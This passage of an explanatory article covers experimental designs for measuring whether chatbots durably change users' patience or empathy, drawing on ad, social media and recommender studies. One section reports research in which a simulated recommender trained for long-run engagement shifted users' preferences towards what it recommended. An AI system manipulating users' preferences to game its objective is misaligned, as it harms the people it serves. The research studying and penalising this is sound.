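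Paying half of each group for correct answers would show how much of the skipping was due to unwillingness to work without pay, and a separate set of easier problems would measure skill. With as many people as Zhao and colleagues recruited, and no dropout, the basic comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.22. That is enough to detect an effect as large as the one on skipping in Liu and colleagues' first experiment, but not one as small as in their second.

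## How changes in users were measured for recommender systems

Advertisers and social networks had to distinguish lasting changes in users from passing reactions long before chatbots became popular, and researchers can adapt several of their methods. A recommender system uses mostly people's past clicks and viewing to predict how likely each person is to respond to each post, video or product it could show them. It then puts the items with the highest predictions at the top of that person's feed. Search engines choose advertisements in a similar way.

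### Different ads first, the same ads afterwards

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to the current version of its product (A) and others to a new version (B). *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google's search advertising team adapted such tests to study "ads blindness", in which people become less inclined to click on ads. The opposite change is called "ads sightedness".

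An ordinary A/B test can't isolate either of them. Suppose group B sees more ads than group A for three months, and by the end it clicks on 4.2% of them while group A clicks on 5.0%. Some of the gap may arise because the extra ads are less relevant, so that people would have clicked on fewer of them even on the first day. Only the rest is a change in the people. If *C* is the click rate, its first argument is the ads a group sees now, and *h* is the ads it saw over the previous three months, then

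$$C(B,h_B) - C(A,h_A) = \underbrace{C(B,h_B) - C(A,h_B)}_{\text{immediate effect}} + \underbrace{C(A,h_B) - C(A,h_A)}_{\text{learned effect}}$$

Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to isolate the learned effect by estimating the immediate effect with a statistical model and subtracting it. The immediate effect varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and even small variations can hide the learned effect.

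They solved the problem by adding a "post-period" after the experiment, in which both groups saw the same ads, so the immediate effect was zero. If the former group B now clicks on 4.7% of ads and group A still clicks on 5.0%, the learned effect is −0.3 percentage points, and the immediate effect during the experiment must have been −0.5 points. They also compared the groups before the experiment, when both saw the same ads, to check that random assignment had worked.

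A search engine has enough traffic to detect such small differences. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5.0% to 4.7% would require about 80,000 ad views per group, even if all the views were independent.

A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends. To follow the change as it happens, Google also draws a new random set of users every day from a large pool that normally sees the ads of version A, and shows them version B for that day only. These users see the same kind of ads as the long-standing group B but are used to version A, so any difference in behaviour between the two groups is the learned effect so far. In ten such experiments, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve and then flattened out, at about the same rate in each group. These curves describe whole groups rather than individual users. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues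 (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, also designed experiments to follow how members' behaviour changed as they saw different ads.

The learned effects depended on the quality of the ads people had seen before. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) measured quality by how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were. A technical fault is unlikely to explain the effects, because there is no reason its impact would vary with ad quality. Google trusted the results enough to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years.

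Google's method tracked cookies, which are small files in a browser, rather than people. Anyone who deletes their cookies gets a new identity and may end up in the other group. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) points out that this biases estimates of learning. It proposes a way to estimate learning without changing how a company runs its experiments, but with this approach a seasonal change in the treatment's effect can look like learning.

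A changed willingness to click on ads fits the definition of a disposition, though a very narrow one that applies only when an ad appears on a Google results page. The change may instead be just a belief that the ads there are poor. Post-period measurements can't distinguish the two, because both would outlast the treatment.

### A post-period for chatbots

Researchers could use the same design to find out whether an agreeable chatbot changes its users:

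| Period | Group 1 | Group 2 | What a difference between the groups would reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | Ordinary model | Ordinary model | Chance or faulty assignment |
| Six months | Agreeable model | Neutral model | Immediate reactions and learned changes |
| Four weeks after | New model | Same new model | Mainly learned changes |

During the last four weeks, researchers could count how often people who describe a quarrel ask what the other person may have been thinking. They could also give questionnaires on patience and empathy and collect ratings from partners. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, people answered the final questions straight after talking to their assigned version, so the results combine both effects.

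The final model should be new to everyone. If both groups finished on the neutral model, only the group that had used the agreeable model would experience a change, and its members' annoyance at losing that model could look like a lasting effect.

Even if both groups use the same model, a chatbot that remembers six months of conversations will reply to them differently. Recommender systems have this problem too, because an experiment changes what people click on and the system uses those clicks to choose what they see next. To give both groups the same treatment, researchers would have to clear the chatbot's memory and any saved instructions for both.

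Users also influence the replies by what they write. Someone accustomed to agreement may type "tell me I was right", and the new model may do so. The request reflects a learned change in the user, but the reply then affects the user too. To avoid this feedback, researchers could show everyone the same prewritten replies and record their reactions, or measure behaviour away from the chatbot.

The timing of the measurement also matters, because users keep learning during the post-period. If the groups differ in the first few days but not after a month, users probably formed an expectation and quickly revised it. A gap that lasted for many months would be better evidence of a changed disposition.

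A company could run a much longer comparison with a holdout group, a random set of users who don't receive the changes everyone else gets. Collis explains in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that platforms keep such groups to measure the cumulative effect of many experiments over longer periods. Facebook, for example, has withheld ads from 0.5% of its users since 2013. A chatbot company might withhold a warmer conversational style from a random group for several years while giving them every improvement in accuracy. Keeping the group on an old model would be simpler, but many of them would probably leave for a better product.

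### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

In a 2018 experiment, published in 2020, researchers randomly chose which of 2,897 Facebook users to pay to deactivate their accounts, and found that deactivation reduced political polarisation. Two of the lead researchers then helped run a much larger study before the 2020 US presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The trial that paid people to give up AI assistants used a similar control group, which abstained for one day.

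At the end of the study, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Deactivating Facebook improved a combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The *p*-value for the Instagram effect rises from 0.016 to 0.14 after a correction for the many outcomes the researchers tested, so the effect may be due to chance.

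These are small effects on recent feelings, which are only distantly related to patience or empathy. The study is more useful because it indicates how large and careful an experiment has to be to detect such effects. Participants who agreed to deactivate still used the platform on 15 to 20% of days, compared with about 90% for the control group, and the researchers adjusted their estimates for this. Dropout differed by only about two percentage points between the groups. The extra people who stayed would have had to differ from everyone else by about three standard deviations for this gap alone to create a false effect of 0.060 standard deviations, which is hardly possible. The dropout gap in the trial of AI assistants was nearly 12 points.

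Many people also filled the time with other apps. According to tracking software on some participants' phones, deactivating Facebook reduced its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9. People who deactivated Instagram moved all of the 20 minutes they saved to other apps. The earlier experiment, which relied on people's own reports of how they spent the time, found a larger shift to offline activities. Trials that take chatbots away should therefore track what replaces them, because people might turn to a search engine for advice instead of going back to asking friends.

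Allcott and colleagues also used their data to check what they would have found without random assignment. The usual correlational methods gave results that differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. Readers of panel studies of chatbots therefore can't assume that a correlation overstates the harm and adjust it downward.

Meta, which owns both platforms, invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 1% took part. The researchers weighted the results to resemble the wider population, but they had no measure of how attached people were to their accounts. They also caution that the effects could differ if many people deactivated at once, since one person who leaves Facebook still has friends who use it.

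### Paying people to cut down for three weeks

Deactivation experiments can't easily show whether using a product makes people want to use it more. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this with temporary payments. According to The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), they divided an experiment with 1,933 people into three-week periods and offered some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their social media use in the third period, after which the payments stopped.

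If use depended only on present incentives, it should have returned to normal straight away. If it is partly a habit, people who have used social media less for three weeks should want it less afterwards. The size of the habit is

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{difference in use after the payments end}}{\text{difference in use during the payments}}$$

Suppose the unpaid group uses social media for 150 minutes a day throughout, while the paid group drops to 90 minutes during the payments and rises to 130 afterward. The reduction shrinks from 60 minutes to 20, so the persistence is 20/60, or one third. In the actual experiment, the temporary incentives had persistent effects.

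Participants learned three weeks in advance whether they would receive the payments. Anyone who understood that use is habit-forming had a reason to cut down immediately, to make the paid weeks easier. The researchers concluded that people give little thought to habit formation. If the same is true of chatbot users, asking them whether they are becoming reliant will reveal little.

The experiment also gave some people a tool for setting daily limits on their phones, and they used social media substantially less. This suggests that people wanted to use it less than they did. According to The Hamilton Project, the research attributes about a third of social media use to digital addiction, meaning habit formation and self-control problems.

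For chatbots, researchers could pay people to change how they use the product instead of how much. For three weeks, they might pay a random half of participants to work on each problem for ten minutes before asking for help. If these participants kept doing so after the payments ended, their earlier tendency to ask immediately was partly a habit. A later test without AI could show whether they had also become more persistent. Random assignment would make this better evidence than Liu and colleagues' comparison of people who sought hints with people who sought answers.

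### Switching a feed algorithm on and off

Researchers can also leave people on a platform and change only what it shows them. For three months around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with ones that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

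Other researchers have questioned this result, partly because of the partnership with Meta. Under its terms, the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication, but Meta still controlled the platform. Companies can change an algorithm during a study without outsiders knowing. If Meta had toned down its ordinary feed around the election, the two groups would have had more similar experiences than the researchers intended.

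A more important objection for chatbot research is that participants had already used the algorithmic feed for years, so switching it off could not reveal a change that had already become permanent. Studies in which people give up AI have the same limitation.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could switch the algorithm on for some users and off for others.

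| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (*p* = 0.014) | −0.06 (*p* = 0.081) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | 0.12 (*p* = 0.004) | 0.02 (*p* = 0.453) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 (*p* = 0.824) | 0.00 (*p* = 0.883) |

The figures are in standard deviations and compare people who switched with similar people who kept their feed. If the algorithm's effect on opinions were fully reversible, switching it off would have moved people about 0.12 in the liberal direction. They moved 0.02 the other way, which is indistinguishable from no change. A small sample doesn't explain this, because the switching-off comparison had three times as many people as the switching-on comparison. The estimates for switching on and switching off add up to about 0.14, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24.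 A fully reversible effect would give a sum of zero, so switching on and switching off had unequal effects.

But people had chosen their original feeds, so the two comparisons involve different kinds of people. Those who began with the chronological feed were slightly older and more often college-educated. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics. They acknowledge, though, that people who want more control over what they see may both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly to an algorithmic one.

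They also found a likely reason for the inequality, which is that switching the algorithm off doesn't make anyone unfollow an account. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, 11.7% of people followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Even the first group's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts because of whom they now followed.

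The lasting change may therefore be more in which accounts people follow than in their opinions. Someone who unfollowed those accounts might drift back to their earlier views. The Scimex news release *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes the effects as persisting after users return to a chronological feed, but this is an inference, because the experiment did not switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people.

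How strongly people identified with a party did not change. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, while deeper political identities may take much longer. Patience and empathy may also change slowly, in which case a seven-week trial could change what people think of chatbots without changing either trait. But party identity is not fixed in every experiment. In a 2025 experiment cited by Gauthier and colleagues, independent researchers used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in people's X feeds, which changed how people felt about the opposing party.

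Chatbot users also have equivalents of followed accounts. They save instructions for how the chatbot should behave, the chatbot stores memories about them, and they may have stopped calling the friends they used to ask for advice. A trial that only replaces the model leaves all of this unchanged, so it may find no effect even if years of use have changed people's lives.

Researchers could study first exposure even among people who already use chatbots, because companies keep adding features. When a company introduces a new kind of memory or a more emotional voice, it could release the feature to a random half of its users some months before the rest. Researchers could then compare the effect of receiving the feature with the effect of losing it later. A browser extension would let researchers outside the company run a similar experiment on a chatbot's replies, for people who use it on a computer.

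### Simulating how preferences would have drifted

All these experiments expose people to a system before anyone knows how it will change them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating the changes in advance from records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose.

Their method represents each item and each person's preferences as lists of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item's value to that person, *u*·*x*. It then assumes that people choose more valuable items more often, according to

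$$P(x) = \frac{e^{\beta\, u\cdot x}}{\sum_{x'} e^{\beta\, u\cdot x'}}$$

where the sum covers all the items on offer and β measures how consistently people choose what they value. (This β is unrelated to the effect size.) The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a neural network on past records to estimate a person's next preferences from what they have seen and chosen so far, so that the formula predicts their next choice well.
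2. Simulate that person using a new recommender. The network estimates their preferences, the formula generates a choice, and the simulation adds the choice to their history before repeating the process.
3. Compare the simulated preferences with those the person would have developed otherwise.

The last step needs a baseline, because people's tastes change even without a new recommender. Suppose someone's interest in politics rises from 40 to 50 out of 100 under the new recommender. If it would have risen to 48 without it, the recommender's effect is only 2 points. If it would have fallen to 35, the effect is 15 points. This is Holland's comparison between two possible outcomes for one person, applied to taste.

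Carroll and colleagues approximate natural drift by simulating a recommender that offers items at random. They acknowledge that this is a substitute for an ideal they can't observe, in which people could see everything available and choose freely how to develop. Scrolling through random videos is also an unusual experience, so the resulting drift may not be very natural.

The researchers tested the method on 10,000 simulated histories. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement changed users' preferences so that they liked what it recommended, pushing them towards a small region of possible preferences where their choices were more predictable. Its average engagement score was 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a recommender that considered only the next choice. But when the researchers valued the same chosen items by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations,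 the long-run recommender scored −1.09 and the other scored 2.01.

Adding a penalty for such shifts raised the long-run recommender's score on natural preferences to 4.57 and lowered its engagement by about 30%, to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it would matter to most companies.

These scores were calculated using the true rules by which the simulated people changed. Researchers studying real users would have only the neural network's estimates, which were too high. For the unpenalised long-run recommender, the network estimated a score of 2.05 on natural preferences when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised version above the unpenalised one, so it might help a company choose between designs even though its estimate of the size of the shift was badly wrong.

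The results also depend on assumptions about people. Suppose someone chooses between two videos worth 1 and 0 to them. With β = 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that they pick the first. A year later, they pick it 88% of the time. They may now value it at 2, or they may still value it at 1 but choose more consistently, so that β is 2. Both explanations predict the same choices, so more clicks can't distinguish them without an assumption about β.

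Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates remained fairly accurate when the choice formula was somewhat wrong. A worse formula also predicted choices less well, which would help researchers notice the error. But checking how well the formula predicts choices can't reveal mistakes like the one about β. The simulated people also changed according to an economic theory in which people adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy, while real people have other reasons to change, such as new beliefs about the world. The researchers also designed the simulation so that manipulating users would benefit the recommender.

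The method uses "preference" to mean what someone would choose at a particular moment, which is closer to a state than to a disposition. Carroll and colleagues accept that this doesn't capture long-term preferences well. Estimating patience this way would be even harder, because it would require a model of both how patience affects what people type and how a chatbot's replies affect their patience, and nobody has good evidence for either.

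Random recommendations also have no useful counterpart in conversation, because people would soon stop using a chatbot that answered at random. Researchers would have to choose another baseline, such as a neutral chatbot, a search engine or no AI at all, and each would give a different estimate of how much the chatbot had changed someone.

### Conversations instead of feeds

Google can show the same ad to two groups, and the study of the platform X could classify posts that anyone might see, but a chatbot writes a new reply each time. Researchers therefore need to score millions of different replies for qualities such as agreeableness to describe what people were exposed to. Errors in those scores make any link with later behaviour harder to detect.

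Conversations with chatbots are also private, so researchers depend on histories donated by users or on the company. By contrast, Gauthier and colleagues could look up the accounts that 2,387 consenting participants followed, because X makes those lists public.

The outcomes differ even more. A search engine records clicks on the same page as the ad and can easily collect 80,000 observations, but a chatbot's logs don't record how patient a user is with a child. A company that ran a flawless post-period on millions of users would learn only how they treat the chatbot, unless it also recruited some of them to answer questionnaires and be rated by their partners.

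Many people use several chatbots, and each company can randomise only which version of its own chatbot they get. Someone who receives a less agreeable version may discuss their quarrels with a competitor's chatbot instead, which would make the effect look too small. Tracking software like that used in the Facebook experiment could show which apps people had opened, but not what the other chatbots had told them.

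Chatbots are easier to study than Facebook in one respect, because experiments that assign people individually should miss less of the effect. Facebook is useful mainly because other people are on it, so giving it up alone is very different from everyone giving it up. A chatbot works much the same whether or not a user's friends have one. Individual assignment still misses what happens when both partners in a marriage take their arguments to a chatbot.

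Chatbots also improve more at some tasks than at others, which makes another comparison possible. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) notes that when engagement rises after a new model comes out, marketing, news coverage or the time of year may be responsible. It proposes comparing people who use the chatbot for different tasks, since an update may greatly improve programming help but barely improve writing help.

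The same idea could apply to dispositions. Suppose an update makes a chatbot more agreeable about personal matters but leaves its programming help unchanged. If empathy then falls by 0.05 standard deviations among people who mostly discuss personal matters and by 0.02 among programmers, the difference in differences is −0.03. This comparison has the same weakness as the study of Replika users' posts, since people who discuss personal matters with a chatbot may be having a worse year than the programmers.

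## From effects over weeks to effects over years

Most trials that assign people to a chatbot last three to five weeks. Suppose one of them finds that daily use lowers patience by 0.05 standard deviations after four weeks. Five years of use might lower it by much more or leave it unchanged.

### Growth, levelling off and adaptation

If the effect grows steadily, it increases by 0.0125 standard deviations a week and reaches 0.65 after a year. If each week adds less than the one before, the effect levels off. A common curve for this is

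$$E(t) = E_{\max}\left(1 - 2^{-t/h}\right)$$

where *t* is the number of weeks of use, *E*<sub>max</sub> is the final effect and *h* is the half-life, the time the effect takes to reach half its final size. With a half-life of four weeks, the 0.05 at four weeks is half the total, so the effect approaches 0.10 and stays there. People may also adapt. For example, slow friends might irritate them until they learn to expect instant answers only from machines. The last column of the table assumes that the effect halves every four weeks after the first four.

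| Weeks of use | Steady growth | Levelling off | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 26 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 52 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A trial with 800 people in each group and a good test of patience at the start would estimate each effect to within about 0.07. At eight weeks, it could hardly distinguish the paths. At 26 weeks, it would easily distinguish steady growth from the other two and have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that had levelled off at 0.10.

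If the effect levels off slowly, six months is too short to distinguish this from steady growth. With a half-life of a year, the effect would be 0.28 at 26 weeks, close to the 0.33 expected from steady growth. The difference would be clearer after one year (0.48 compared with 0.65) and after two (0.72 compared with 1.30). Testing people at 4, 12, 26 and 52 weeks and then once a year could cover both quick and slow levelling off.

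Technology companies have studied how effects change over time in their own products. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, though their size often changes. At Pinterest, for example, a badge feature raised daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. When a social network changes how it ranks posts, the effect on daily users can have a half-life of about a month.

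Changes to content quality are an exception. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer safeguards against clickbait and other poor content. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. An agreeable chatbot might similarly please people for a month and disappoint them later, so a good result at four weeks would be little reassurance.

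Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, randomly divided almost 35 million listeners to the music service Pandora into nine groups that heard different amounts of advertising for 21 months. Listeners were about three times as sensitive to the ads over that period as a short experiment would have suggested. Two outcomes of the same treatment can also develop at different speeds. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports another Pandora experiment, in which the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months. If users' attachment to a chatbot levels off after two months, researchers therefore can't assume that their patience has too.

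### How much traits change in therapy, coaching and ordinary life

None of these commercial experiments measured a disposition. Studies of psychotherapy give a better idea of how far a trait can move. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts et al., 2017) combined 207 studies that had tracked traits during an intervention, usually therapy. Traits changed by a *d* of 0.37 over 24 weeks on average, and emotional stability changed most.

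Regression to the mean probably explains part of the change in the studies without a control group. But the changes also appeared in experiments, including some with people who were not in distress. Roberts adds that the changes lasted well over a year after therapy ended, with no sign of fading. He tentatively concludes that therapy changes traits and not just states.

Most of the change came in the first month, and it levelled off after three months, which was the finding that most surprised Roberts. If chatbots affect people similarly, a three-month trial would detect most of the effect. But a decline through lack of practice could be much slower.

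Another benchmark comes from a smartphone coaching chatbot that people talked to every day. *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 1,523 people who chose a trait to change and received coaching for three months. People who wanted to increase a trait rated themselves higher on it (*d* = 0.52), and people who wanted to decrease one rated themselves lower (*d* = 0.58). Friends, relatives and partners noticed a smaller increase (*d* = 0.35) and no significant decrease. The changes were still present three months later.

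These figures probably overstate the coach's effect. The control group waited only a month before getting the coach too, so the three-month figures are before-and-after changes. Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* and note that only 552 participants, or 36%, completed the questionnaire at the end of the coaching. People who felt they were making progress may have been more likely to stay. The changes were also narrower than the trait names suggest. People who wanted to become more extraverted reported a large increase in sociability but no clear change in the other parts of extraversion.

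Traits also change without any intervention. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022) combined longitudinal data on about 240,000 people and found that people's traits shift, on average, towards greater maturity over their lives. Narrow traits were less stable than broad ones, so patience might change more easily than agreeableness.

Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, used eight panel studies with 166,971 participants to estimate how fast personality changes. Average levels of the Big Five traits moved by 0.017 to 0.026 standard deviations per year of age, counting both increases and decreases. That adds up to about 0.09 to 0.13 over five years. Between the ages of 15 and 90, the net change ranged from 0.22 for agreeableness to 0.78 for extraversion.

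Steady growth in the effect now looks implausible beyond a few months. At a steady rate, the effect would reach 0.65 standard deviations after a year, which is well above the average change in therapy and larger than the net change between ages 15 and 90 in four of the five traits. After five years it would reach 3.25 standard deviations, and the average user would be less patient than about 999 in 1,000 people had been before.

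Unlike the patients and coached participants, most chatbot users are not trying to change, which suggests a smaller effect. But someone who uses a chatbot for an hour a day spends 365 hours a year with it, compared with about 50 for a patient who sees a therapist every week. An average effect of 0.1 or 0.2 after several years therefore seems possible. An average above 0.4 would be surprising enough that response shift or uneven dropout would be the first explanations to check.

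An effect of 0.10 would be too small to notice in any one person but could still matter across a population. If 2.3% of people are now below a given level of patience, and everyone's patience fell by 0.10, that share would rise to 2.9%, an increase of about a quarter.

### How many people a long study needs

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect *d*, the number of people a trial must recruit for each of two groups is about

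$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \times \frac{1 - r^2}{q}$$

where *r* is the correlation between scores at the start and the end, and *q* is the share of participants who remain. Without a test at the start, *r* is zero.

| Design, for *d* = 0.10 | People per group |
|---|---|
| One test at the end, no dropout | 1,570 |
| Also a test at the start, correlated at 0.70 | 800 |
| The same, but only 37% remain | 2,150 |
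| The same, and 90% of the chatbot group but also 30% of the control group use chatbots | 6,000 |

The 37% is the share of Character.AI users in the panel study by Zhang and colleagues who answered again after a year. In the last row, imperfect compliance reduces the observed effect to 0.06, according to the earlier formula.

A correlation of 0.70 is also optimistic for a study lasting years, because people's earlier and later scores become less correlated as time passes. If the correlation fell to 0.50 after five years, the third design would need about 3,200 people per group. Recruiting more people makes up for the precision lost through dropout, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if those who leave have changed differently from those who stay. It may be better to spend the money on keeping 800 people than on recruiting 2,150.

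### When the chatbot changes during the study

A five-year trial launched at ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would have started with a text-only chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that users often can't see updates to the model, its memory or the company's policies, though these updates may substantially change users' relationship with the chatbot.

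What such a trial estimates is the effect of a sequence of chatbots. Sigerson and colleagues express a person's outcome as

$$Y_t(Z_1, Z_2, \ldots, Z_t)$$

where *Z*₁ is the version the person used in the first period, *Z*₂ the version in the second, and so on. If patience falls over five years, the trial can't show whether the first version or the fourth was responsible.

Researchers could give everyone each new model but keep the difference between the groups constant, as companies do with holdout groups. For example, one group could always get a more agreeable version. After every update, the researchers would ask both versions the same few hundred test questions to check that one was still more agreeable.

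Another remedy is to recruit a new cohort every year, randomly assign its members to the chatbots of the day and follow each cohort for several years. Suppose the effect after one year is 0.10 for people who start in 2027 and 0.04 for people who start in 2029. Newer models may be less harmful, or the later participants may have already changed before the trial began. Recording everyone's earlier use would help separate these explanations. The team would need to keep the early cohorts in the study, because five cohorts with one year's exposure each can't replace one cohort with five years' exposure.

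### Finding people to compare users with

As more people use AI, fewer will agree to go without it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced software developers. Developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In an experiment that began in August 2025, more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were leaving some tasks off their lists for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

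METR concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated the benefit of AI, because the missing people and tasks were those for which AI helped most. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which explains some of the refusals. A trial that measures patience could similarly lose the people whom AI has affected most.

Staggered access avoids a permanent control group by randomizing when people receive something, so that everyone eventually does. An employer might give a new assistant to a random third of its staff in 2027, another third in 2028 and the rest in 2029. For two years, researchers could compare people who had it with people who were still waiting. After that, they could compare only longer use with shorter use. If the effect had a half-life of four weeks, people would score almost identically after one year of use and after three, and the researchers would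 find no difference even if the assistant had affected everybody.

An encouragement design lets everyone choose whether to use conversational AI, so nobody has to wait or stop. Researchers offer a random half of the participants something that makes use more likely, such as a free subscription or a training course. They then divide the difference in patience between the two groups by the difference in use, as in the calculation for the Italian ban on ChatGPT. A course that also taught people to plan their work would bias the result, because it could affect patience directly. The design also needs very large samples. If the offer raises the share of users from 50% to 70%, a true effect of 0.10 appears as 0.02, and the study needs 20,000 people per group instead of 800. The result applies only to people whose use depends on the offer, and they are unlikely to be the most devoted users.

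Encouragement may be more useful for changing how people use chatbots. For example, a study could pay a random half of existing users to try each problem before asking for help. If most of them took up the habit, the sample could be much smaller, and the study would not need anyone who avoids AI.

Companies can keep a holdout group for longer than most academic teams can run a trial. Collis and co-authors studied Facebook users nine years after the company began withholding ads from a random group. Among 53,083 people, those with and without ads did not differ significantly in how much they valued Facebook. But the study could sample only people who still used Facebook. If ads had driven away those who disliked them most, the remaining users would have been unusually tolerant of them, and the comparison would have missed part of the effect. A chatbot company could reduce this problem by also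 surveying people who had closed their accounts.

### Effects on other people

Chatbot users may also change the people around them who don't use chatbots. Suppose that using a chatbot lowers someone's patience by 0.10 standard deviations, and that living with a user lowers it by 0.04 because impatience spreads between partners. If a trial assigns one partner in each couple to a chatbot and the other to the control group, the users' patience falls by 0.10 and the controls' by 0.04, so the trial will measure an effect of 0.06. If both partners used chatbots, each partner's patience would fall by 0.14.

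To measure both parts, researchers can assign whole households, giving a chatbot to both partners in some, to one in others and to neither in the rest. Assigning larger groups, such as workplaces, would cover effects between colleagues but requires more people, because members of a group resemble one another. The sample grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups. For couples with a ρ of 0.20, the 800 people become 960. For workplaces of 50 people, even a ρ of 0.05 raises the number to about 2,800.

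Some effects reach everyone. If chatbots lead a whole country to expect email replies within minutes, people in the control group will feel pressure to reply quickly too, and researchers won't be able to detect the effect by comparing people within that country.

### Predicting later effects from early ones

Companies rarely wait years for a result. They use short-term outcomes, called surrogates, to predict later ones. For patience, researchers might first use an older panel study to estimate

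$$\mu(s, x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\; X = x\,]$$

the average patience *Y* after five years among people with early outcomes *s*, such as attachment and patience at four weeks, and starting characteristics *x*, such as age. This prediction is called a surrogate index. They would then run a four-week trial, calculate the index for each participant and compare the group averages.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out this method's three assumptions. Assignment in the short trial must be as good as random. The early outcomes must carry all the information that assignment gives about the later outcome. And the early outcomes must predict the later outcome in the same way in the old data and the new trial.

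The second assumption is doubtful for chatbots, because people keep using them after the four weeks, and later use may change people in ways that the first month doesn't show. A common cause, such as a stressful job, could also make people quick to become attached to a chatbot and less patient years later. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such confounding can lead researchers to overestimate long-term effects. A change may even improve the short-term outcome while worsening the long-term one, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

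The choice of surrogate can reverse the predicted long-run trend. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of warm chatbots fell while attachment to them rose. A researcher would therefore predict a fading influence using appeal as the surrogate, but a growing one using attachment.

Surrogates have done fairly well over short periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days of 200 Netflix experiments with the results on day 63. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But of the changes that had a significant benefit on day 63, the method identified only 79% in one analysis and 65% in another. The predictions also covered only seven weeks ahead and used early values of the same outcome the company wanted to predict.

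Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate a surrogate without at least some long experiments. No long experiment has yet measured how chatbots affect patience or empathy, so a surrogate index for either would be guesswork. Researchers could still use early outcomes to choose which chatbots to study for longer.

### The ethics of years of exposure

Someone asked to avoid AI for five years could lose a job or find school harder. Paying participants more would help with recruitment, but might tempt people who need the money to agree to terms that are bad for them. Researchers can more easily justify withholding one feature, such as a warmer voice, or delaying access to a product that is already in short supply.

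Assigning people to use a chatbot for years could harm them. A researcher who strongly suspects that an agreeable chatbot makes people less empathetic shouldn't assign them to use it for five years to test this. A trial is easier to justify when experts disagree about the effect and both chatbots being compared are already on sale, since participants might have chosen either one. Even then, the trial could change participants in ways that persist after it ends.

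Nobody would notice a fall of 0.10 standard deviations in their own patience, so participants can't protect themselves by watching for harm. An independent committee could compare the groups every year and stop the trial if the difference passed an agreed limit. That limit would need to be stricter than the usual 5% significance level, because five checks at that level would give a false alarm in about 14% of trials of a harmless chatbot. Stopping early would leave the five-year effect unknown.

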